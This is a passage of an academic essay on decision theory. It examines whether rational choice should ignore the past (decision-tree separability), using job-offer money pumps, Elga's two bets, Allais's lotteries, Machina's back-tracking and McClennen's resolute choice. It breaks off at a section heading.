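Kauppinen applies this to a woman who has paid $120 for a concert and then gets a free ticket to see a band she likes more on the same night. The formal theory of preference allows her to prefer using the ticket she paid for. Kauppinen still considers this irrational, because the $120 is gone whichever band she sees, and using the ticket wouldn't make it a better purchase. He thinks the past does matter when a present choice can change the past's value for the agent. For example, Jerry, a lawyer and recovered alcoholic,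 has job offers from two equally worthy charities. One works with young people, many of whom have drug or alcohol problems. By taking that job, he could make some good come of his worst years. Kauppinen thinks this is a reason to take it, even if Jerry would be just as happy and do just as much good at the other charity.

Jerry's two options differ in a way that matters, but it is hard to say the same of A⁻ with and without the earlier offer. Turning down A was not a struggle or an achievement that the orchestra job could redeem. The job-seeker would have the same work and pay as someone who never had the better offer. Unless she minds the missed $100 for its own sake, Broome's limit seems to imply that she should treat A⁻ as the same outcome in both cases.

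However, "only her preferences between the remaining options matter" may not follow from "her preferences take into account everything she cares about". At node 2 the job-seeker still prefers A to A⁻. A critic of separability can say that she should use this preference to judge her choices as a series, and that a series ending in A⁻ is bad because she could have had A. A defender would answer that this preference is a reason to choose A over A⁻, which she can no longer do, but not a reason to choose B over A⁻, because it has nothing to do with how good B is.

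The defender seems right about B, but the critic doesn't have to claim that B is better than A⁻. The critic can say that rationality also requires an agent's choices to fit together, much as it requires her beliefs to be consistent. So they disagree about whether the job-seeker should judge her choices one at a time or as a series. The argument from what she currently cares about assumes that she should judge them one at a time.

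Separability allows the past to influence her choice, so the disagreement is narrower than it may look. Because she has a preferential gap between A⁻ and B, she has to pick somehow. She may toss a coin, or she may pick B because she remembers turning down A. Separability only implies that picking A⁻ would be no less rational.

### Elga's two bets

Another argument for separability compares two people who have the same options, beliefs and desires but different pasts. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes this comparison in a debate about belief. Suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Many philosophers think that such evidence doesn't justify any exact probability, and that you should have a range instead,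 say from 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees, and his argument uses two bets on a proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow.

| Choice | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet one only | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet two only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

A woman called Sally has to accept or refuse bet one, and immediately afterwards she has to accept or refuse bet two. She knows this in advance, and her opinion about H won't change in between. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last. If her probability for H were an exact number p, her expected gains would be:

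- Bet one: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p
- Bet two: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet one would be worth accepting if p were below 60%, and bet two if p were above 40%, so she would accept at least one of them whatever p was.

But suppose Sally's probability ranges from 10% to 80%. Her expected result then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5 on bet one, and from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10 on bet two. It seems she may accept or refuse either bet. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, although she could have had $5 for certain. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would do this. He admits having no further argument for it, and just asks the reader to imagine such a case vividly.

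Sally's problem resembles the job-seeker's. Once she has refused bet one, she can end up with nothing or with bet two alone. The certain $5 corresponds to A, and nothing corresponds to A⁻ because it is a worse version of the $5. Bet two alone corresponds to B because across Sally's range it is sometimes better and sometimes worse than either $5 or nothing. The main difference is that the job-seeker could get A by signing once, whereas Sally has to accept both bets to get her $5.

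Elga argues that if Sally may refuse bet two when it is the only bet she is ever offered, she may also refuse it after refusing bet one. In both cases, she gets nothing if she refuses bet two, and wins $15 or loses $10 if she accepts it. Her beliefs about the rain are also the same. The two situations are therefore alike "in every respect that she cares about", and Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both.

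This is the subtree test, with a reason for accepting it. Elga uses it to argue against ranges of probabilities. If Sally may refuse bet one, and may refuse bet two whatever she did before, then she may refuse both, which he considers absurd. He concludes that a perfectly rational agent would have an exact probability. Someone who rejects separability can avoid this conclusion by saying that Sally must accept bet two because she refused bet one.

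Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested experimentally whether people satisfy separability. They gave different groups the same decision after different histories, and found no evidence that the histories affected what people chose. This suggests that separability is not an unnatural standard for ordinary people, but it doesn't show that ignoring the past is rational, and the participants may have preferred one of their options anyway.

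### The rules that Elga rejects

Elga challenges his opponents to explain how a range of probabilities should limit what an agent may do. He considers several rules and thinks none of them works.

The most permissive rules allow Sally to refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts this result because he thinks an agent need not base both choices on the same probability. Teddy Seidenfeld has heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds, and he replies that "cowards may be rational". Elga finds it implausible that someone who cares only about money could rationally give up a sure $5.

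A strict rule avoids this by requiring Sally to bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to her. It is strange for her evidence to justify an exact price when it is too vague to justify an exact probability.

Elga thinks a better rule would let Sally refuse bet two on its own but not after refusing bet one. He discusses three proposals of this kind.

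- **Narrow:** By refusing bet one, Sally narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, and she then has reason to accept bet two. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without any new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.
- **Plan:** When Sally refuses bet one, she forms a plan to accept bet two, and she must then carry it out. Elga asks whether she minds breaking her plans. If she does, she no longer cares only about money. If she doesn't, he thinks "Don't break plans!" is no more plausible as a requirement of rationality than "Don't break mirrors!".
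- **Sequence:** Sally may refuse bet one and may refuse bet two, but the sequence of both refusals is irrational. Elga replies that she would then have to accept bet two to remain perfectly rational, though only if she had refused bet one. So rationality would again require different things in situations that are alike in every respect she cares about.

Elga's answer to Plan is convincing if the only reason to keep a plan is that one would mind breaking it, but defenders of resolute choice deny that this is the only reason. His answer to Sequence is less convincing. Under Sequence, refusing bet two is permitted in both situations, and only the pair of refusals is irrational. Sequence therefore satisfies separability, which is about the status of single options. To rule out Sequence, Elga needs the further claim that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.

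### Replies on behalf of imprecise probabilities

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that he overlooked a rule that lets Sally avoid the loss. She chooses the option whose lowest expected gain is highest, taking into account what she predicts she will choose later. If she has refused bet one, accepting bet two has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, so she would refuse it and get nothing. If she has accepted bet one, refusing bet two has a lowest expected gain of −$5 and accepting it guarantees $5, so she would accept. Because she foresees this, she accepts both bets and gets $5.

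With this rule, Sally satisfies separability and keeps her range of probabilities. But the rule doesn't allow for preferential gaps like the job-seeker's, because it assigns each option a number and so ranks any two of them. It also has some odd results. Elga mentions that an agent who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant.

Jake Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* that Elga has not shown that only agents with exact probabilities can meet his requirement. Chandler also doubts that the requirement is plausible, and shows that at least one theory that uses ranges of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of it.

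In *Credal Dilemmas*, Sarah Moss defends some agents who refuse both bets. She compares someone with a range of probabilities to someone in a moral dilemma, who must side with one of two conflicting values when she acts but may later change her mind. Sally might side with the higher probabilities in her range when she refuses bet one, then change her mind and side with the lower ones when she refuses bet two, even though her evidence and her range stay the same.

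Elga stipulates that Sally's opinion about H doesn't change, but Moss's reply still raises a difficulty for him. He allows that the same evidence may make more than one exact probability reasonable. Suppose it makes both 70% and 30% reasonable. A woman who starts at 70% refuses bet one. If she then switches to 30% for no reason, she also refuses bet two, and so gives up a certain $5 without ever having a range of probabilities. If her switch is irrational only because of what she believed a moment earlier, then the past matters to what is rational now. If it isn't, a perfectly rational agent who changes her mind can give up a certain $5.

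### One person at different times

According to the time-slice view of rationality, what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Moss defends this view, and so does Brian Hedden in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), partly by appealing to puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroyed someone and made two exact copies of her. It would be unclear whether either copy was the same person as the original, but neither copy should have to settle this before deciding what to believe. If that is right, the original's beliefs can't affect what a copy should believe just because they were the copy's own earlier beliefs.

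The time-slice view seems to support separability, because an earlier choice is not a present mental state. But the job-seeker's memory of turning down A is part of her present state of mind, so the view doesn't rule out that this memory makes A⁻ irrational. However, Hedden also thinks an agent should treat information about her own attitudes at other times like information about other people's attitudes. If a stranger had turned down A on her behalf, it would be odd to say that she now had to take the orchestra job. If she should treat her earlier self like a stranger, the same goes for her own refusal.

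Hedden also uses the comparison with other people to question what a money pump can show. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. It doesn't follow that either was irrational. Hedden thinks an agent's earlier and later selves can similarly each choose rationally, yet together end up with a predictable loss. If he is right, the job-seeker can keep both separability and her preferential gap, and accept that she may lose $100. Sally can likewise refuse both bets, contrary to Elga's main premise.

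Gustafsson answers that the comparison fails because an agent's successive selves share their preferences. The two prisoners want different things, since each cares about his own sentence. If both wanted only to minimize their total sentence, and the second knew what the first had done, they would both stay silent. In a money pump, the agent has the same preferences throughout, so a conflict between her selves can't explain the loss, and Gustafsson blames the preferences themselves.

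This is a good answer when an agent's preferences force her to take a loss, as the professor's did. Its implications for the job-seeker are less clear. Suppose two friends with exactly her preferences are choosing one job for her. The first decides whether to sign for A, and if he doesn't, the second chooses between A⁻ and B. If the first turns down A and the second picks A⁻, they have lost $100 without any conflict between them. The second could have prevented this by treating the first's refusal of A as a reason to pick B. He would have given up nothing, and if they are working towards the same ends, it seems reasonable to expect this of him. So if the job-seeker's selves are more like these friends than like strangers, Gustafsson's answer to Hedden also gives her some reason to take the lost offer into account.

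## Whether chance events that did not happen may matter

The job-seeker lost job A by turning it down, but people can also lose options through bad luck. In the version of her problem where the orchestra draws lots, she loses B if the other player wins. Separability applies to both cases, and some of the best-known objections to it concern branches that chance has ruled out.

### Allais's lotteries as two trees

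In Maurice Allais's gambles, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and each of four lotteries pays according to the number.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather have a certain million than run even a 1% risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Each preference seems sensible on its own, but no utility function u fits both. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then

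u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0), so 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0), so 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M).

The two results contradict each other. The preferences violate the independence axiom, which Hammond derived partly from separability.

We can see how separability is involved by letting the agent choose after part of the draw. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, adapts two such decision trees from the economist Mark Machina. In both, the agent first learns only whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1–89 or tickets 90–100. If it is among tickets 90–100 (an 11% chance), she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The trees differ only in that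 tickets 1–89 pay $1 million in the "rich" tree and nothing in the "poor" tree.

Thoma's agent, Frieda, has Allais's preferences. In the rich tree, planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing L1, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing L2. In the poor tree, the same plans amount to L3 and L4. To act on the preferences she has before the draw, Frieda must take the certain million in the rich tree and gamble in the poor one. But by the time she chooses, tickets 1–89 have been ruled out and the rest of the tree is the same in both cases, so the subtree test requires the same options to be acceptable in both.

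Frieda could pass this test and still choose differently in the two trees if she were indifferent between the certain million and the gamble. Thoma rules this out by adding a small amount to one option. This breaks the tie the same way in both trees, and presumably leaves Frieda's preferences among the four lotteries unchanged.

### What Frieda stands to lose

Suppose Frieda prefers the certain million when she looks only at what is still possible after the draw. If she satisfies separability, she takes it in both trees. In the poor tree she therefore ends up with L3, although she preferred L4 at the start.

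Suppose someone offers, before the draw, to bind Frieda to the gamble for $100. She predicts that she would otherwise take the certain million, so she pays and gets L4 less $100. If she had refused the offer and then gambled of her own accord, she would have had $100 more on every one of the hundred tickets.

Gustafsson constructs a money pump that needs no binding and works whichever of the remaining options Frieda prefers. In a version with convenient numbers, she holds a voucher that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails, so she gets one of the two lotteries she likes less. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace L3 with L4, or L2 with L1, for $200. She will accept either offer if her preferences are strong enough.

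But the two swaps together leave her chances unchanged. Before the toss, her voucher gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a coin toss between L4 and L1. Frieda can therefore see in advance that she will spend $200 and be no better off. If the exploiter offers to go away for $100, she pays, although she could have kept her voucher for free by refusing every offer.

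Both losses depend on separability. After heads, Frieda pays to replace L3 with L4 because she compares them as if no coin had been tossed. Someone who still took the tails branch into account could carry out the overall plan she liked best and would have no reason to pay the $100.

### Machina on risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends taking into account chance events that did not happen. He says that a risk Frieda ran, but that did not materialize, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. Similarly, the five apples someone has already eaten affect whether she now wants a sixth. If Frieda's preferences depend on past risks in this way, asking what she would choose if she had never run the risk is asking about a different situation, so he thinks that using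 separability against her begs the question.

Machina's alternative is for her to look back through the tree. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, call this back-tracking. At a choice node, the agent matches each option with the prospect that the whole tree gives her if she takes that option there. Suppose she had a probability α of reaching the node and would otherwise have received r. She then prefers x to y at the node if and only if

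αx + (1 − α)r ≻ αy + (1 − α)r.

In both of Frieda's trees, α is 0.11. In the poor tree, r is $0, so she compares L4 with L3 and gambles. In the rich tree, r is $1 million, so she compares L1 with L2 and takes the certain million. Under this rule, as *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes, an agent's later choices always match her earlier ones, so Frieda has no reason to pay anyone to bind her, and Gustafsson's exploiter gets no money from her.

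If Frieda satisfied the independence axiom, r would make no difference, and back-tracking would give the same answers as separability. The two methods conflict only for people who violate independence, and a defender of separability needs a separate argument against them.

Elga gives one such reason by comparing people who have the same options but different pasts. Suppose Frieda is in the poor tree and a friend with the same preferences is in the rich one. For both, the winning ticket is among tickets 90–100. Both can get the same amounts of money with the same probabilities, and both care only about money. Under Machina's rule, Frieda should gamble and her friend should take the million, because ticket 40 would have paid them different amounts. That seems odd when both know that ticket 40 didn't win.

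Someone who back-tracks must also decide how far back to look. Suppose Frieda got into the rich tree by winning a raffle with a hundred numbers. If she looks back only as far as the draw, she takes the certain million. If she looks back to the raffle, the certain million becomes a 1% chance of $1 million, and the gamble becomes a 0.1% chance of $5 million and a 0.89% chance of $1 million. With such small chances of winning anything, someone with her preferences may well prefer the gamble. So what she should do could depend on whether the diagram starts with the raffle or with the draw, and it's hard to see why either would be the right starting point. Under separability the starting point doesn't matter, because both diagrams contain the same subtree.

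### One treat and two children

In Machina's most persuasive example, as Gustafsson retells it, a mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to doing either. This violates independence. Since she is indifferent between those outcomes, replacing Abigail with Benjamin on one side of the coin should make no difference. Tossing the coin should then be no better than giving Benjamin the treat however it lands.

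Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother can now give Abigail the treat, give it to Benjamin or toss again. She had the same three options before the toss, and only tossing was acceptable. The subtree test therefore seems to imply that only tossing is acceptable now. The same will be true after the next toss, so she must go on tossing forever and neither child gets anything. A sensible mother gives the treat to Abigail, and if Benjamin asks for another toss, she tells him he has had his chance. She is appealing to a branch that can no longer be reached, and most parents would agree with her.

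Gustafsson replies that this description of the outcomes is incomplete. The mother must care about fairness, or she wouldn't prefer the coin. For her, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is therefore a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". Before the toss, she could pick a child or let the coin decide. After the toss, she can respect a fair result or overrule it, and tossing again is one way of overruling it. The two sets of options are different, so separability allows her to toss once and then stop.

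This seems right about the mother, but it is less clear whether Frieda can say something similar. She might claim that getting nothing is worse if she has passed up a certain million, because she would regret her choice. Regret could explain why she prefers L1 to L2 when she chooses before the draw. But it can't explain why she chooses differently in the two trees, because gambling means passing up a certain million in both the poor tree and the rich one.

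Disappointment is more promising, since it depends on what Frieda expected. In the rich tree she was almost sure of becoming a millionaire, so getting nothing would be a greater shock than in the poor tree. If she wants to avoid this shock, her outcomes differ between the trees and she may satisfy separability. But Thoma points out that someone could have Allais's preferences and care only about money, and such a person can't appeal to disappointment.

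### Which outcomes may be told apart

A defender of Frieda could go further and include the whole tree in the description of each outcome. Frieda would then be choosing, for example, "$1 million after escaping an 89% chance of nothing". The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Thoma cites, calls this global individuation. Under this description Frieda no longer violates separability, because an outcome of the poor tree can never occur in the rich one. But nobody else could violate it either, so separability needs a limit on how outcomes may be redescribed.

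Broome's limit on redescription is that two outcomes count as different if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson proposes a slightly different principle, that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

The two principles give different results for some preferential gaps. Suppose the law firm and the orchestra were so unlike that rationality required everyone to have a preferential gap between them. Nobody could then rationally prefer either job to the other, so Broome's principle would treat them as the same outcome, which is absurd. Gustafsson's principle would still treat them as different outcomes, because a preferential gap is not indifference.

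Broome gives an example of how such a limit works. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. The man explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if his only alternative was Rome. He therefore distinguishes between two ways of staying at home, so his preferences are no longer cyclic.

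Gustafsson accepts this only because the man cares about cowardice, and thinks it would be irrational to care about the list of alternatives as such. Suppose the man also preferred mountaineering to staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. Staying at home wouldn't be cowardly in that case, so this amounts to preferring mountaineering to staying at home without cowardice, and he has a cycle again, which he can't escape by pointing out that the alternatives were different.

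Gustafsson admits that his principle goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, because someone has to judge what it makes sense to care about. Those who think people may care about anything will reject the principle, but then they have no limit on redescription.

Broome's and Gustafsson's limits do not settle the dispute with Machina, though, because whether Frieda may distinguish "$1 million that could easily have been nothing" from "$1 million that I would probably have won anyway" is more or less the original question of whether risks already borne may matter. Still, it is fair to use these limits to challenge Frieda to explain why the difference matters. The mother can say what is good about a fair toss, and the man can say what is bad about cowardice, but if Frieda cares only about money, it is hard to think what she could say about her million.

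### "A⁻ when I could have had A"

The job-seeker could also try redescribing her options, saying that at node 2 she is choosing between "A⁻ when I could have had A" and B, and that she prefers B. This is an instance of what Gustafsson calls the Fine-Grained Approach. In its basic form, an agent who has adopted a plan cares about sticking to it, so each outcome includes whether she did. More generally, she may care about how she arrived at an outcome given the rest of the tree. For example, she may have an overriding preference not to fall for money pumps.

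If this preference is rational, the job-seeker has no preferential gap at node 2 and will not end up with A⁻. But Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about money pumps for their own sake. At node 2 her lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and he sees no reason for her to care that she once had it.

He may seem to undermine his own argument here, because if it is irrational to care about falling for a money pump, it is unclear why falling for one would be a sign of irrationality. He answers that the agent fails by the standard of her own preference for more money. It is irrational for her to pay for something while she could still keep it for free, but it need not be once she can no longer have it for free.

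In some money pumps, however, the agent loses her money before anything is sunk. In the last version of the professor's problem, the dean asks for $20 in his first offer, while the candidate can still keep his original contract. Perhaps the candidate could refuse simply to avoid the money pump.

Gustafsson answers by reasoning back from the last offer. If the candidate refuses the first offer, he can no longer be money-pumped, so his dislike of money pumps gives him no reason to turn down the later trades. He will therefore end up with contract B, as before. Since he can foresee that he won't keep A, he should compare only A⁻ with B. He prefers A⁻, and he could refuse it only out of a dislike of money pumps as such.

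Gustafsson seems right that it is strange to care about the bare fact of a lost offer. Under his principle, the job-seeker can still count any embarrassment about it as part of A⁻.

Even this may not help her much. Her gap between the two jobs remained after a pay cut of $100, so it may also remain after the same pay cut and some embarrassment. The embarrassment would give her a reason to choose B only if it were bad enough to settle a comparison between two careers.

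### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma argues that even if everyone agreed about the outcomes, these trees would not show that Frieda should change her preferences. Thoma uses "separable" in a different sense, calling preferences separable if they satisfy the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom. So Frieda's preferences are non-separable whatever she does in a decision tree. Thoma asks about Frieda's ends, specifically whether she cares about prospects in their own right or only about outcomes.

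Suppose she cares about prospects in their own right. She is right to take the certain million in the poor tree if the correct standard is what is open to her now, but she should gamble if it is what was open to her at the beginning. She can satisfy whichever standard is correct without changing her preferences.

Thoma adds that if people may care about prospects in their own right, hardly any preference is irrational. Someone who loves certainty could prefer a guaranteed $10 to a coin toss between $11 and $12. Or suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and she could add more for free if one particular friend wins. She may decline so that their chances stay equally good, though the extra candy would make one friend better off and nobody worse off.

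Now suppose Frieda cares only about outcomes. It is then a real mistake for her to pay $100 to bind herself, because she ends up with less money than she could have had, whichever ticket wins. But on this view her preferences between prospects are only means to getting good outcomes, and rationality constrains them only loosely. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and values each one equally. He can keep 40 cookies or give them up for an even chance of 100. Neither choice clearly serves his love of cookies better, though it would be strange to give up 99 for the same chance.

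If this is right, Frieda may gamble after the draw even though she prefers the certain million. She can therefore refuse to pay the $100 and then either gamble or take the million. Either way, no other course of action would have given her more money on every ticket, so she avoids the sure loss while keeping Allais's preferences.

Gustafsson answers Thoma that one can accept both of the standards concerning prospects and blame any conflict between them on the preferences that produce it. This answer bears only on the first half of this dilemma, and Thoma anticipates it. She says that if both standards define Frieda's ends, Frieda should look for a compromise between them, and rationality doesn't require her to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

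Whether Thoma or Gustafsson is right depends on what sort of standards Frieda has. A woman who wants to spend every evening with her children and also to finish her novel has conflicting ends, but nobody thinks she is irrational for keeping both. If Frieda's standards are like these ends, Thoma is right. Gustafsson's argument works only if they are requirements, so that falling short of either is irrational. He can then appeal to his view that there is no rational luck, and conclude that preferences that can force such a failure are irrational. But each standard can seem plausible on its own without both being requirements, and Gustafsson doesn't show that they are.

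On the other half of the dilemma, Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the time, as Frieda would if she gambled while preferring the certain million. But if she cares only about outcomes, it isn't obvious why it would be irrational to act against a preference between two prospects when she could just as reasonably have had the opposite one.

Thoma's argument weakens the case for decision-tree separability less than one might expect. If Frieda cares only about outcomes, then after the draw both options are acceptable in both trees, so she passes the subtree test. Her only possible mistake is paying the $100, and she makes that decision while every branch of the tree is still open. The job-seeker, by contrast, must reject A⁻ after turning down A to avoid ending up worse off than she could have been, and her reason for rejecting it would be a branch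 she can no longer reach.

### Do people look back?

Economists developed theories without the independence axiom largely because many people violate it. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) reports an experiment, with real money, on whether these people also look back in the way that Machina recommends. The common ratio effect is related to Allais's example. People prefer a certain prize to a probable larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the experimenter reduces both probabilities in the same proportion. Someone who does this must violate at least one of a small set of principles about choice in decision trees. The experiment tested four such principles, including separability, without assuming any of them.

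Their participants violated timing independence, which is roughly the principle that it should make no difference whether someone chooses before or after an earlier risk is resolved. A person in Frieda's position would violate it if she committed to the gamble when she had to decide before the draw, but took the certain million when she could decide afterwards. A sophisticated or naive chooser would behave this way, but someone who follows Machina would not.

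The 2010 experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer was a more direct test of separability. Each participant made a single choice for real money, between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. The experimenters varied only what came before:

- One group simply made the choice.
- Another group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen. Six of the squares were losing ones, and anyone who picked one got nothing from the task.
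- A third group had to pick six of the eight squares one after another, and only one square was a losing one.

In the last group, the chance of surviving all six picks was 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/4, the same as for a single pick in the second group.

If the survivors used back-tracking, they would compare a 25% chance of £8 with a 20% chance of £14. Given the common ratio effect, more of them should take the risk than in the group that simply chose, and it should make no difference whether they had survived one pick or six. Psychological research on mood suggested instead that people who have just been lucky become more careful when the stakes seem serious, so six lucky picks in a row should make people more careful than one. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence of either effect. The two effects could have cancelled out, but it would be a coincidence for that to happen both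 after one pick and after six.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory seems to go the other way. Cubitt and colleagues mention a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal?*, which suggests that contestants' willingness to take risks depends on how lucky they were earlier in the game. But the study had no data on contestants who faced essentially the same decision after different histories, so it is not a clean test.

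A later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, had the same people choose in several problems with different timings. It found that the size of the probabilities is an important factor in whether people treat a lottery with several stages as a single lottery with the chances multiplied together. Back-tracking requires this multiplication, so people who don't do it can't be relied on to look back as Machina recommends, even if they think past risks matter.

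These results make Machina's rule less plausible as a description of how people choose, but they provide little evidence about the job-seeker's case. In the experiment with the squares, chance alone made the other branches unreachable. To be in her position, a participant would have had to turn down a guaranteed £9 before choosing between £8 and the gamble.

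## Keeping to a plan: resolute choice

Before the lottery draw, Frieda predicted that she would take the certain million, so she paid $100 for someone to bind her to the gamble. She could have saved the money by deciding to gamble and then doing it. Edward McClennen recommends this approach, which he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out, even when she would have chosen differently without it.

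McClennen gives a practical argument for this. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he points out that sophisticated choosers will sometimes pay fees like Frieda's, while a resolute agent keeps the money and so does better by her initial preferences. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, similarly suggests that paying to remove later options may be "a needlessly roundabout route" if rational people can simply stick to their decisions.

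### A candidate who refuses every trade

Resolute choice is also a common reply to money pumps. The candidate for the university job prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for A⁻ (A minus $20), then for B, then for C, stopping once he accepts. If he reasons by backward induction, he accepts the first offer and loses $20. A resolute candidate can keep A for free by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan.

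As long as he expects to keep A, he is happy to refuse A⁻ and B, because he prefers A to both. Only the last refusal in this plan goes against his preferences, since he would rather have C than A. His other ways of avoiding the fee also require him to refuse something he prefers to what he ends up with. He must turn down B to end up with C, or A⁻ to end up with B.

McClennen's argument is weaker here than in Frieda's case. Frieda had a favourite plan before the draw, but the candidate has none, because for each contract there is another that he prefers. When he adopted his plan, he preferred keeping A to paying for it, but, as Gustafsson points out, he also already preferred swapping A for C. So he can't justify the last refusal by saying that it is what he originally wanted.

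McClennen also has to answer the objection that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute ends up behaving like a myopic chooser. If so, sophisticated choosers would lose nothing, because the better plan was never available to them. McClennen needs to explain what makes the candidate refuse when the dean finally offers him C.

### Acting against one's preference

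The simplest explanation is that the candidate still prefers C but keeps A because that was his plan. The decision problem is then unchanged, but his choice violates separability, since someone with the same preferences who held A and received only the last offer would accept it. Gustafsson considers such a refusal irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the candidate cares about, so if he prefers C all things considered, he has no reason to keep A.

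The best-known answer comes from the philosopher David Gauthier. According to *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017), Gauthier thinks we should judge methods of deliberation by how well they serve us, and single acts by whether the best method recommends them. In his main example, taken from Hume, two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first will get help only if he can sincerely promise to return it. But once his own crop is in, he would rather stay at home. If he always does what he prefers at the time, his neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both farmers harvest alone.

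Under Gauthier's method, the farmer may break his promise only if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. The farmer therefore helps his neighbour. The candidate keeps A, because without his plan he would have ended up with A⁻. The method doesn't support every commitment. Suppose a tenant threatens to move out unless her landlord repairs the boiler, and he refuses. If moving out would leave her worse off than if she had said nothing, she may stay.

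Gustafsson replies that the comparison with A⁻ was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies by the last offer, when the candidate's alternative is C, which he prefers to A. Thoma mentions a similar worry from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that such an agent lets "the dead hand of the past" move her.

Thoma raises a further problem for Gauthier's view, which arises when people's preferences change. At the start of a coffee break, a woman would most like to watch one episode of a television show, and she would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she would most like to watch a second, though she still prefers having watched one to having watched none. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch two, so she watches none. By Gauthier's method, she should watch one and stop. But by the preferences she has after the first episode, the best method of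 deliberation is one that lets her watch both. Gauthier has no fixed standard for choosing between these two methods.

The farmer does have one, because he always prefers mutual help to harvesting alone. The candidate's preferences are also constant, but they form a cycle, so they don't determine which outcome his method should aim at.

### Changing the preference

McClennen denies that resolute people act against their preferences. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he says that a resolute agent always does what he most prefers to do at the time, although his preferences among actions may differ from his preferences among outcomes considered separately. One interpretation is that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. On this interpretation, once the candidate has decided to refuse every offer, he prefers A to C, so he refuses C willingly.

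This satisfies separability, because anyone who now preferred A to C would also refuse. But it changes the decision problem, in which the candidate's preferences were supposed to stay the same. Gustafsson adds that refusing the first offer and changing one's preferences is a different option from just refusing it, so it needs its own branch in the tree. If changing his preferences would give the candidate sleepless nights that he considers as bad as losing $50, he would rather pay the dean $20. Gustafsson needs only one possible case of this kind, since he thinks that preferences are irrational in every case if they force someone to be irrational in even one.

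His more basic objection is that someone who has to give up cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded the point. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He is untroubled by the finding that real people don't let others pump them for money indefinitely, because if they change their preferences to avoid it, they have learned the argument's lesson.

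The best answer is that the candidate may not have to give up his cyclic preferences for good. McClennen thinks preferences that vary with context can be useful and therefore rational, so the candidate could suspend his cycle while dealing with the dean. Thoma lends this some support in her dissertation, where she argues that preferences between whole options, such as the contracts, rest on more basic desires, such as those for money and prestige. These desires may permit several rankings of the contracts, in which case using one ranking today and another tomorrow need not be a mistake.

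This answer defends someone who usually has cyclic preferences, but it doesn't defend acting on them in a money pump, since he escapes the pump by not having them there.

### Losing the ability to deviate

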